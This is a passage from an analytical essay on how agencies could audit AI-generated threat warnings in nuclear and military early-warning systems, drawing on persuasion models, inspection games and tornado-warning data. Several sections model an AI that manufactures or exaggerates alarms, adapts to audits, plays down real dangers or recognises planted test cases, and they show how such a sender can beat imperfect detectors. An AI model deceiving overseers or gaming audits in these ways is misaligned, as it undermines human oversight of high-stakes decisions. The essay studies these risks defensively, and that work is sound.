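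Tools like these could make a hold very short, which is useful when a missile's flight takes half an hour. A detector for faulty equipment might also have helped in 1980, when a bad chip produced false reports of an attack. But these tools check whether something has been launched, so they would be little help with an AI's written assessment that a rival intends to attack next month, when there is no launch yet for infrared sensors to detect. Agahi also warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a real launch is a threat, and that operators may rely on it too much.

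In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams proposes fail-safe reviews of the whole system. These are independent, periodic checks of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Like Shanahan, Williams is concerned about AI's influence before anyone gives an order, so she wants all reviews to cover the AI used for intelligence analysis and decision support. She argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or can be tested adequately.

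Her case for the wider scope is convincing. A review confined to launch controls would never have examined the tool that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. A periodic review cannot establish whether a particular alarm is true, but auditors can use it to establish beforehand which reports involve AI, how long each check takes, how often the check is wrong, and whether staff can reach a second source of evidence at three in the morning. These findings supply the values of *k*, *h* and *f*, which the hold rule needs and which would otherwise be guesses. Reviewers could obtain them by sending alarms of known origin through the system without telling the staff on duty.

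### Whether a hold gives an attacker time

The serious objection to holding an alarm is that every hour of delay helps an attacker who is already on the way. People could easily say they are holding an alarm when they are really waiting for certainty, which Copple criticises.

The rule can account for the danger by including *r*, the chance that the attack comes, or the last moment for an effective response passes, before the check is finished. Holding a true warning then loses an average of *r* × D on top of *k*. With a perfect check and A = 10, D = 5 and *k* = 0.5 as before, the band changes as follows.

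| Chance that the check finishes too late | Hold between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% and 90% |
| 20% | 14% and 88% |
| 50% | 24% and 80% |
| 80% | 32% and 50% |
| 85% | The edges meet at 33% |

At first, the lower edge moves much more than the upper one, so the objection is mainly a reason to immediately accept alarms that are probably true. It is a much weaker reason to hurry over an alarm that is 70% likely to be manufactured. The alternative to holding that alarm is to discredit it, and if the warning is true, discrediting it gives the attacker even more time than holding it would.

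Precautions reduce the risk further. If those taken at the start of a hold would prevent half the loss from an attack during the check, a 50% chance of finishing too late does only as much harm as a 25% chance without them. The band is then 16% to 87%, as long as the precautions add little to *k*. The objection succeeds when precautions cannot protect anything important and the attack may be hours away. By the morning of 6 October 1973, for example, another day of checking would have done Israel more harm than a needless call-up.

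Every hold needs a deadline, which officials should set by counting back from the last moment when a response would still work. If the check is unfinished by the deadline, the auditor must decide by applying the ordinary discrediting threshold to the current probability that the alarm is true. If the agency lets an unfinished hold lapse instead, it discredits the alarm, even when it thinks the alarm is probably true.

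## When the AI adapts to the audit

The threshold formula assumes that manufactured alarms have a fixed frequency and fixed telltale signs, whatever threshold the auditor picks. This is true of clutter on a radar screen, but an AI may change its behaviour when the threshold moves, and the figures that justified the threshold may then be wrong.

An AI system can adapt to the audit without plotting anything. If a developer retrains it on which of its alarms passed, the training will favour whatever passes. A foreign intelligence service that has tampered with the system may also respond to what leaders believe. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, applies in both cases because behaviour changes according to what is rewarded. If a system exaggerates in a fixed way regardless of reward, the ordinary threshold still works.

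### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard model of persuasion. In its main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, while a judge wants to convict only those who are at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result.

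Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of those 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

She does this knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation she is still right in 70, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

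Now suppose the prosecutor is an AI that always wants leaders to act, and the leaders are the judge. Their estimate of the danger, averaged over all the reports they might receive, must equal the base rate. If the base rate is 5% and they act only when their estimate is at least 25%, the AI can get them to act at most 5/25, or 20%, of the time. Raising the response threshold to 50% cuts this to 10%. The table shows the AI's best result over 1,000 periods, 50 of them dangerous.

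| Response threshold | Periods in which leaders act | Needless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 150 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 75% | 67 | 17 |

Suppose leaders lose 1 for each needless action and 3 for each missed danger, which gives a response threshold of 25%. If they ignore the AI, they miss 50 dangers and lose 150. If they follow it, they take 150 needless actions and also lose 150, so the AI's information is worth nothing to them. If they could commit to a threshold of 50%, they would lose only 50, because the AI would have to provide better evidence before they acted.

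Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the extreme case in which the receiver can promise to refuse unless certain, which leads the sender to reveal everything. Such a promise is dangerous when certainty is impossible. If an honest AI's best estimate is 40%, the leaders' expected loss under these assumptions is 1.2 if they do nothing and 0.6 if they act. A stricter threshold helps only if the AI has better evidence to supply.

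The model also implies that an AI which only wants action will always warn of a danger it has seen. In the example, none of the 800 periods without an alarm is dangerous. An auditor who suspects an AI only of alarmism can therefore take its silence as reassuring.

### Where an AI adviser may not fit the model

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor commits to an investigation before knowing the result, and cannot hide or alter what it finds. They think this assumption is reasonable when the law requires disclosure, or when the test is public, as with registered drug trials. The assumption partly holds for an AI, because the same trained model writes every report and an auditor can learn how it tends to report by running it on old files. But an operator can change the AI's instructions overnight, and the AI may behave differently in a crisis.

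Without commitment, the sender can do no better than the model's 20% and may do worse. Some senders can still reach that limit. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs an equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone) in which a sender who has promised nothing gets the same result by disclosing experiments and their outcomes. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), a patient sender's concern for its reputation can replace a formal commitment. Reputation seems less likely to work for threat warnings, because leaders may never learn which alarms were true.

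The ceiling also assumes that leaders understand how the AI reports. If they wrongly believed it was honest, it could sound an alarm every month and they would act every time. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) cites laboratory experiments by Fréchette and colleagues that broadly support the persuasion model. But experimenters can explain the rules to their subjects, while nobody can explain an AI's reporting rules to a president reading its assessment.

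Finally, the basic model assumes that leaders have no information of their own. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) points out that such analyses usually leave out fact-checking by the receiver, even though real receivers do check.

### Why better detection may not help

Min and Ederer add a detector that flags some false statements and never flags a true one. In the example with a 25% threshold, the AI raised 150 false alarms over 1,000 periods. If a detector flags half of them, the AI can raise 300, and 150 still go unflagged. If it flags 80%, the AI can raise 750 with the same result. Leaders act in 200 periods and lose 150, as they did without a detector. They begin to gain only when the detector flags more than 84%, because the AI then runs out of quiet periods for false alarms.

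This result is bleak partly because a sender caught in the model loses only the one alarm. An agency that withdrew a system after the first flag would give it, or whoever had tampered with it, a reason to stop. The model also assumes that the two sides share no interests. *Lies and consequences* studies a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's, and finds that even weak lie detection can make full honesty an equilibrium.

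*Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* finds that lying does not fall steadily as detection improves, so an agency can't assume that a better detector means fewer lies. The published hit rates for deception tests were measured on models that had not adapted to those tests, so they may be a poor guide to how many manufactured alarms would get through once models adapt.

Independent evidence has a similar weakness unless it is strong enough to change a decision alone. Suppose satellite data indicate danger in 80% of dangerous periods and 20% of quiet ones. That signal alone raises the probability of danger from 5% to 17%, so leaders with a 25% threshold would not act on it. Checking the AI's original 200 alarms against the satellite data would reduce the leaders' loss from 150 to 60. But an AI that adapted could raise 600 false alarms instead of 150. The satellite data would wrongly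 confirm 120 of them and miss 10 real dangers, returning the loss to 150.

If the satellites instead report danger in 90% of dangerous periods and 5% of quiet ones, their report alone raises the probability of danger to 49%, and leaders would act on it. They could ignore the AI and lose only 62.5. No matter how the AI adapts, it cannot make well-informed leaders lose more than that, because they can rely on the satellites alone.

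### The inspection game

These models assume that leaders receive every check without spending any resources. A real agency has the resources to audit only some alarms thoroughly, and it can punish manufacture when it finds it. Arms-control inspectors have the same problem when they use limited resources to check whether a state is keeping to a treaty that it may want to break. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the theory of such inspections to work on disarmament in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) explains that the analysis assumes any violation is strategic.

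The violator here is whoever gains from a manufactured alarm. This could be the AI itself, if training has left it with such an aim, or an outsider who has tampered with it. The state loses 1 whenever it runs a thorough audit, which always finds the truth. If a manufactured alarm gets through, the state loses 10 and the violator gains 2. If the audit catches it, the violator loses 6, perhaps because the agency withdraws the system.

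| | Honest report | Manufactured alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Thorough audit** | State −1, violator 0 | State −1, violator −6 |
| **No thorough audit** | State 0, violator 0 | State −10, violator +2 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always audits, the violator stays honest and the audits are a waste. If the auditor stops, the violator starts manufacturing alarms, and the auditor has to resume auditing. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, in which each side chooses at random with set probabilities.

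Let *p* be the chance of an audit. The violator's expected payoff is −6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from manufacturing an alarm and 0 from honesty. These are equal when *p* is 2/8, or 25%. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is manufactured. The auditor loses 1 by auditing and expects to lose 10*q* by not auditing. These losses are equal when *q* is 10%.

The audit rate of 25% depends only on the violator's payoffs. It equals the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty, because only that rate leaves the violator indifferent between honesty and manufacturing an alarm. The violator would always be honest at a higher rate and never at a lower one. If the state's loss from a false alarm were 20 instead of 10, the equilibrium audit rate would stay at 25% and the rate of manufacture would fall to 5%. If the penalty rose from 6 to 18, the auditor would need to audit only 10% of alarms,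 but the violator would still manufacture 10% of them.

The ordinary threshold depends only on the state's own costs and the base rate. When the AI adapts to the audit, the violator chooses the rate of manufacture, and so might bring about on purpose the worst case that a minimax rule guards against.

### Announcing the audit rate

The auditor can do much better by announcing the audit rate and keeping to it. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this "inspector leadership" and builds on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. If the auditor commits to a rate at or just above 25%, the violator does best by being honest. The state then loses only the cost of the audits, about 0.25 per alarm, instead of 1 in the equilibrium without commitment.

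It is hard to keep auditing at the promised rate. Once the policy works, every audit finds an honest report, and someone looking to save money will propose fewer audits. At any rate below 25%, the AI again gains by manufacturing warnings. Von Stengel suggests using a verifiable random device, which he compares to a roulette wheel, so that others can confirm that the inspector is keeping to the promised rate.

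He also studies inspectors who have a fixed number of inspections to spread over several periods. Suppose an agency can afford one thorough audit in three months, and the penalty for manufacture equals the gain. It should audit in the first month with probability 25%, in the second with probability 25% and in the third with probability 50%. An early audit uses up the budget and leaves the remaining months unprotected. The schedule stays the same however many violations the auditor has already missed, which is useful because the auditor doesn't know that number. (This holds only if the penalty is proportional to the gain.)

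In von Stengel's model, under inspector leadership, the violator stays honest while inspections remain and violates in every period after they run out. An agency with a fixed yearly budget for audits could therefore have its worst problems at the end of the budget year. Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection, so that inspections would never run out.

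If a thorough audit catches only half of manufactured alarms, the auditor has to audit 50% of all alarms to deter the violator. If it catches fewer than a quarter, even auditing every alarm is not enough.

### Deterrence when the audit makes mistakes

Audits also discredit some true warnings. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) calculate that when the inspected side knows the rule, the inspector should set the false-alarm rate at the point where that side gains equally from cheating and honesty.

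We can apply this to an audit that scores every alarm with d′ = 2. As before, a violator loses 6 when caught, and we assume an honest adviser loses 2 when the audit wrongly discredits its warning. The gain from a successful manufactured alarm then determines the cutoff.

| Gain from a successful manufactured alarm | Manufactured alarms the audit must catch | True warnings discredited |
|---|---|---|
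| 2 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 76% | 10% |
| 54 | 91% | 25% |

In the top row, a very lenient audit is enough because the penalty is large compared with the gain. In the bottom row, the audit has to discredit a quarter of all true warnings to deter the AI from manufacturing false ones. That may well be too many, and if missing an attack would do great harm, the state might do better to tolerate some manufactured warnings.

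Deterrence also conflicts with the ordinary rule. If deterrence works perfectly, the AI system never manufactures an alarm, so every alarm that the audit discredits is true. The auditor would then have good reason to accept any single suspicious alarm, but always doing so would remove the deterrent. The agency can reduce the conflict by penalizing the AI system, for instance by suspending it for tests, while officials follow up the warning through other sources.

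Deterrence depends on the violator responding to penalties. A developer who could lose a contract probably would, but it is much less clear that a model would unless its training reflects those penalties. Before relying on deterrence, an agency should use alarms of known origin to test whether the system's behaviour changes at all when the audit rule does.

### Random selection

To deter a violator, the agency can publish how often it audits, but must keep secret which alarms it will choose. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) tested different inspection schedules in markets where vendors were illegally selling hake. When inspectors came often and predictably, vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Frequent visits apparently helped vendors learn the schedule. An AI may not learn from audits as the vendors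 did, but the people who train or tamper with it can. An agency that doubles its audits without making them random may gain less than it expects.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several ways of timing outside reviews of AI developers, including fixed schedules, reviews after particular events and unannounced random checks. Fixed schedules are easier to plan and staff, and let reviewers compare results over time. Reviews after an event respond to new risks, though the parties may disagree about whether an event is serious enough to require one. An agency could combine all three by testing the system every quarter, auditing any alarm that might lead to military action, and auditing a random sample of other alarms. The sample should include minor alarms, since an alarm with no chance of being audited carries no expected penalty.

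### Who gains when a true warning is discredited

A state planning an attack wants its target to ignore the warnings, and an AI disposed by training or tampering to play down danger might want the same. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, if leaders would do nothing by default, a sender who wants inaction, unlike one who wants action, gains nothing by informing them. That sender gains when leaders lose information, including a true warning from someone else.

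Avenhaus and Okada assume that a false accusation harms both the inspector and the inspected. This is reasonable for a country wrongly accused of diverting nuclear material, but it fails when a third party benefits from the accusation. A strict audit then reduces the incentive to fabricate warnings but increases the incentive to cast suspicion on true ones.

The discrediting threshold sets how strongly an auditor must suspect an alarm is manufactured before discrediting it. If the auditor starts with a 20% probability that it is manufactured, a threshold of 33% lets one mildly suspicious finding, with a likelihood ratio just above 2, discredit it. At a threshold of 90%, the ratio would have to exceed 36, so an adversary would have to make the warning look far more suspicious.

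Suspicious findings are also weaker evidence if someone else might have caused them. Suppose a certain flaw appears in 40% of manufactured alarms and 5% of true warnings, a likelihood ratio of 8. If a foreign state can make it appear in another 15% of true warnings, the ratio drops to 2, and finding the flaw raises the probability that the alarm was manufactured from 20% to 33% instead of 67%. For each finding, the auditor should ask who could have produced it and whether they would benefit if the alarm were rejected.

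*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) seems to favour a suspicious audit. It finds that aggressive detectors, which flag messages readily, encourage senders to tell the truth, while conservative detectors encourage falsification. But its game has only a sender and a receiver, with no third party who profits when the receiver rejects a true message. An agency that fears a hostile state more than an alarmist AI should therefore give that result little weight.

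A suspicious audit can distort the reports of a well-meaning adviser. Min and Ederer describe a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker still lies to be believed later. An AI that loses credibility whenever its alarms look exaggerated could similarly learn to understate real dangers. Developers can reduce that pressure by training it on what later happened, when that is known, instead of on whether its alarms passed the audit.

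Ashraf Marwan's warning in October 1973 was true, but the man who had run Israeli military intelligence later called him a double agent. If the government had believed that on the morning of the attack, it might have lost even the few hours of warning it had. How much Egypt would have gained depends on what else Israel was watching. Suppose surprise is worth 100 to an attacker. If the target's only warning comes from one AI, discrediting that AI is worth 100. If satellites would reveal the preparations 90% of the time, and officials keep checking the satellite images after the audit rejects the AI's alarm, discrediting the AI is worth only 10.

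## What should move the threshold over time

When a rival goes to war with a neighbour, genuine danger from it becomes more common, so an auditor should want stronger evidence before discrediting any alarm about that rival from then on. Finding that the intercept behind one alarm does not support what the AI wrote about it makes it more likely that the AI manufactured that alarm, but has no bearing on the others.

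### Changes in how much evidence an auditor needs

Under the earlier formula, the auditor discredits an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the findings exceeds the prior odds of a true warning multiplied by D/A. Findings about a single alarm go into the likelihood ratio. Base rates, the AI's incentives and the severity of each kind of error determine how high the ratio must be.

The discrediting threshold, D/(A + D), depends only on the losses A and D. With A = 10 and D = 5, it is 33%. If the auditor estimates that the AI manufactures 20% of its alarms, then to discredit an alarm the auditor needs findings that are more than twice as probable if it is manufactured as if it is true, which is a likelihood ratio above 2. If tests then prove that the model has deceived its users, and the auditor raises that estimate to 50%, the threshold stays at 33% but the required ratio falls to 0.5. The auditor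 should then discredit an alarm unless the findings are at least twice as probable if it is true as if it is manufactured.

| Change | What it alters | Evidence needed to discredit an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The rival goes to war | Genuine danger becomes more common | More |
| The state puts its missiles on submarines | A missed nuclear attack does less harm, so D falls | Less |
| Leaders have less time to decide | Holding an alarm costs more | The same, unless D or A also changes |
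| Tests prove that the model has deceived its users | Manufactured alarms become a larger share | Less |
| Leaders rule out irreversible action on an AI's word alone | A falls | More |
| The developer replaces the model | The old model's record no longer applies | Unknown until the agency tests the new one |
| The press blames the agency for its last mistake | Nothing | The same |

Some of these entries have exceptions. War also gives hostile states more reason to tamper with the AI, and if faked and true alarms both double, the prior odds don't change. Submarines lower D for warnings of a nuclear strike but do little to lower it for a state that fears an invasion.

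Haste mainly makes holding an alarm more harmful. That narrows the range for holding but leaves the threshold where it was, though officials in a hurry may feel that it should change. The threshold would move if leaders no longer had time for a call-up and would answer an accepted alarm with a strike instead, because A would then be larger.

### How much one error should count

After a mistake, officials should adjust the threshold for any information the mistake provides, not for the blame they receive. That information usually justifies a smaller change than the uproar suggests. Suppose two states have had five crises in 50 years. If the audit discredits a warning and a sixth crisis follows, the base rate rises from about 0.83% to 1% a month. The evidence required to discredit the next alarm should therefore rise by about a fifth, but the change in the base rate would not justify doubling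 it.

Mistakes are also evidence of how well the audit works. An audit that discredits 9% of true warnings has a 68% chance of discrediting at least one of the next 12 true warnings, a risk the agency accepted when it chose the cutoff. But it has only about a 2% chance of discrediting four or more. If that happens, the agency should find out whether its evidence has got worse, or whether someone is making true warnings look suspicious, before it changes the threshold.

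In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) feared that the September 11 attacks would lead to "a rush to atone" through changes for their own sake. An agency can guard against this by writing down a reason for every number it changes. A rival's withdrawal from an arms treaty, for example, is a reason to raise the base rate. Fear of another embarrassment is a reason to change a number only if the embarrassment would harm the state, and officials should then estimate that harm.

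### Whether people overcorrect

McClelland's two pairs of errors (the USS *Stark* and the USS *Vincennes*; the September 11 attacks and Iraq) suggest that people overcorrect, but they don't prove it, because anyone looking for such pairs can leave out the errors that don't fit.

These cases also have other explanations. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down the airliner, so its captain already had reason to expect an attack. The September 11 attacks may not have been a missed warning in McClelland's sense. Davis judged from the public record that intelligence agencies had warned of a growing danger of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that officials believed the warning but did not pay for enough protection. If he is right, sounding alarms more readily was the wrong remedy. Davis was defending his own profession, though he acknowledges that hindsight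 may have shaped the agencies' recollections.

The experiments McClelland cites do not show overcorrection either. He names a 1978 experiment by Healy and Kubovy on recognition memory, in which people judge whether they have seen something before. It supports his claim that people's cutoffs move when the payoffs change, but he does not claim that they move too far. The review by Lynn and colleagues suggests that people may adjust too little.

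McClelland also points out that thresholds can move in opposite directions within the same intelligence community. Terrorism analysts learned in 2001, and again after an attempt to bomb an airliner at Christmas 2009, that missing an attack brings more blame than raising many false alarms. Analysts of weapons programmes learned the reverse from Iraq. An agency auditing an AI could easily end up with one team that passes nearly every alarm about terrorism and another that rejects most alarms about missiles, without anyone having compared the harm from missed threats with the harm from false alarms.

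### A measured shift in tornado warnings

The clearest measurement of a threshold moving after a disaster comes from American tornado warnings. In the spring of 2011, tornadoes devastated Joplin, Missouri, and other towns, and people then called for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) compares the warnings issued before and after the disaster.

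Forecasters gave advance warning of about 66% of tornadoes from 2008 to 2011, and 51% from 2013 to 2016. False alarms also fell, while the forecasters' ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones stayed about the same. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, hardly changed. Part of the drop, though, came from a 2012 change that cut the default length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30, since a shorter warning is more likely to run out before the tornado arrives.

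Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider will produce a tornado, and they estimate that d′ was between 1 and 1.35 before the change. With a d′ of 1.2, the move from 66% to 51% would have the following effect per 1,000 storms considered.

| | Tornadoes with advance warning (out of 100) | False alarms | Cost of a missed tornado that would justify the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
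| 2008–2011 | 66 | 194 | About 7 false alarms |
| 2013–2016 | 51 | 108 | About 4.5 false alarms |

Nobody announced that missing a tornado had become less serious. The last column overstates the change in forecasters' attitudes because it doesn't account for the shorter warnings. Brooks and Correia know of no work that estimates the real costs, so we can't tell whether forecasters overcorrected after 2011 or had been warning too readily before. An agency that has written down its cost ratio could answer that question about its own audit.

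### Whether false alarms destroy trust

The usual reason for wanting fewer false alarms is that people who hear too many stop listening. Nautilus reports that the emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, has gone off falsely many times. One resident said that if it had sounded that day, she would have waited and tried to find out whether it was real.

Studies of tornado warnings have tested this on a larger scale, with mixed results. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places by their *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths from a tornado was 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. But they did not observe how people responded to the warnings.

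Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. Yet a county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% of respondents rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. If people had not noticed the false alarms, lost trust does not easily explain their inaction. Something else about those counties may be responsible, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution about the findings.

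A later survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were frequent were, if anything, more likely to act. This was a weak test, however, because the ratio averaged about 88%, so few counties had reliable warnings for comparison.

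On this evidence, false alarms may make people less willing to respond, but how much is uncertain. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and colleagues in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An agency therefore can't protect its reputation simply by warning less.

The harm counted for each error should include any loss of trust in the AI. In the earlier call-up example, A = 1, D = 100 and the threshold is 99%. If each false alarm also makes leaders 5 percentage points less likely to heed the next true warning, and that warning is sure to come, the false alarm does another 5 units of harm (5% of D). A rises to 6 and the threshold falls to 94%. Officials who expect a missed attack to also reduce leaders' trust in the AI should add that harm to D.

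### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

After false alarms, leaders may distrust warnings for longer than householders do. Davis lists memories of warnings that came to nothing among the reasons officials delay or reject preventive action. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, sees this in the French and German disbelief of American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

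Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to the false claims about Iraq two decades earlier and to the Americans' surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. A French insider quoted by Ikani said the French considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". This is one person's account, and the allies had other reasons for doubt. In March 2022 the head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much.

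If past failures did shape the allies' view, the allies should have counted only Iraq, a false alarm that gave some reason to think a new American warning might be exaggerated. In Kabul the Americans underestimated a danger. A service that misses dangers is not more likely to invent them, and its alarms may even deserve more attention because it raises them less readily. An agency that records an AI's mistakes should likewise separate its false alarms from its misses, and its honest errors from any alarms it fabricated.

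### What one staged failure did

An experiment from around 2024 shows how quickly one failure can reduce reliance on an AI. In a simulation, 113 people, most of them without relevant expertise, faced five nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning signs in each crisis and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that the experimenter wrote and attributed to an AI. In the last crisis the signs looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

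Among people whose AI had been right in all four earlier crises, 31% launched. When it had been badly wrong in one of the four, only 9% did, the same share as among people with no AI. Two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, took the same test ten times in each condition. Neither launched without AI advice, but after repeated good advice, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%.

A staged failure is therefore a promising way to train officials not to defer to an AI. But the experiment measured its effect in a crisis where the AI's advice was bad. People who had seen the AI fail may have learned to check it against the other signs, or they may have learned to ignore it. A crisis in which the other signs looked calm and the AI was right would have shown which. Training should include cases like that too, because otherwise officials may come to trust the AI too little.

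### Why outcomes are poor teachers

An agency would normally learn where to set its threshold by looking at what happened after each verdict, but with threat warnings it can easily draw the wrong lesson.

| What happened | What it looks like afterwards |
|---|---|
| Leaders believed a true warning and mobilised, and the rival called off its attack | A false alarm |
| Leaders believed a manufactured alarm and mobilised, and the frightened rival mobilised in reply | A true warning |
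| The audit discredited a true warning, and the rival postponed its attack for reasons of its own | A correct discrediting |
| The audit discredited a manufactured alarm, and an attack that the AI knew nothing about came anyway | A wrongful discrediting |

The warning in the top row is *self-defeating*, because believing it prevents the event. Ikani quotes McCarthy, an earlier writer on warning, who observed that most successful warnings "appear to be false alarms". The alarm in the second row is *self-fulfilling*.

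These effects can badly distort a record. Suppose leaders act on 100 alarms, of which 60 are true and 40 manufactured. Their response deters the attack in half of the true cases and provokes a crisis in a tenth of the manufactured ones. An attack or crisis then follows only 34 of the 100 alarms. An auditor relying on that record would estimate the prior odds that an alarm is true at about 0.5, when they are 1.5, and would demand only a third of the proper evidence before discrediting the next alarm.

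Discredited alarms leave even less of a record, because people tend to stop looking into them. An agency can correct this by investigating a random sample of them as thoroughly as if it had accepted them. In the earlier example, where 71 of every 1,000 alarms were wrongly discredited, sampling one in ten discredited alarms would turn up about seven mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

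### Grading warnings instead of scoring them

Ikani argues that calling a warning a success or a failure hides where the trouble lay. *Beyond the Binary* proposes grading each case on three dimensions, on a scale of five steps from full success to complete failure:

- The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- The process dimension covers whether the warning reached people who could act on it.
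- The political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously and judged it on its substance.

Although the invasion of Ukraine went ahead, the American warnings about it succeeded in Washington by these standards, because the government received an accurate warning in time and accepted it. Leaders who reject a warning for good reasons also do well on the political dimension.

This scheme is useful to an agency deciding whether to move its threshold. If the audit passed a true warning but leaders ignored it, or the warning sat in a queue for two days, the threshold was not at fault and moving it would only produce more errors. Ikani's fear that blunt labels lead to scapegoating and "overcorrections" is plausible, but the paper illustrates the scheme with three cases and does not test whether agencies that use it learn faster.

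The grades cannot replace the counts that the formula needs. To calculate an error rate, somebody must classify each alarm as true or manufactured, and a grade of "moderate success" does not do that. The grades also depend on hindsight, since nobody can judge how accurately analysts understood a threat without knowing what the rival intended. Davis's alternative is to judge warnings by the damage they help to limit rather than by the accuracy of their predictions. This is fairer to warnings that prevent an attack, but it requires estimating what would have happened without them. An agency could sensibly use grades to find out which part of the system failed, and calculate its error rates from cases where it already knows whether the alarm was true.

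### Planting test cases

The agency has to supply those cases itself. Staff can mix alarms of known origin with the real ones and record the audit's result for each. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real bags. For true warnings, staff could disguise old files from before a real attack. For manufactured alarms, they could instruct a model to exaggerate routine material.

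Results from planted alarms do not depend on whether an attack came, so deterrence and provocation cannot distort them. They also help show whether a change in the audit's verdicts comes from a shift in the cutoff or from worse evidence. If auditors discredit fewer planted alarms, both true and manufactured, the cutoff has probably moved. If they discredit more of the true ones and fewer of the manufactured ones, their ability to tell the two apart has declined.

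An agency needs many test cases to estimate the audit's error rate precisely. If the audit discredits 9 of 100 planted true warnings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. If it discredits 2 of 20, the interval runs from about 1% to 32%, which is too wide to justify moving the threshold.

Even a large set of planted cases can provide only the audit's two error rates. The formula also requires how bad each kind of error is and the base rate, which the tests can't measure because staff decide how many true warnings to plant. That choice can also mislead the auditors. If half the planted cases are manufactured but only a fifth of real alarms are, auditors who learn from the tests will suspect too many real alarms. Staff should either match the real mix as closely as they can or tell the auditors how the test mix differs.

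The planted cases may also be too easy. A model that exaggerates because someone told it to may leave more obvious signs than one that learned to exaggerate in training, so an audit that catches the first may miss the second. Auditors, and any AI that helps them, may also come to recognise the tests. An agency can reduce these problems by having outsiders write new cases regularly, but it cannot be sure that the cases resemble exaggerated warnings that nobody has yet detected.

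Tests can also be dangerous. Test data caused the American false alarm of 1979. Planted alarms therefore need a hidden label and someone on duty who can stop them before they reach a commander, so they test the auditors but not the leaders. Staff who see many tests may also mistake a real alarm for another test. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the military asked "Is this real-world or exercise?" when air traffic controllers in Boston reported a hijacking and requested fighters.
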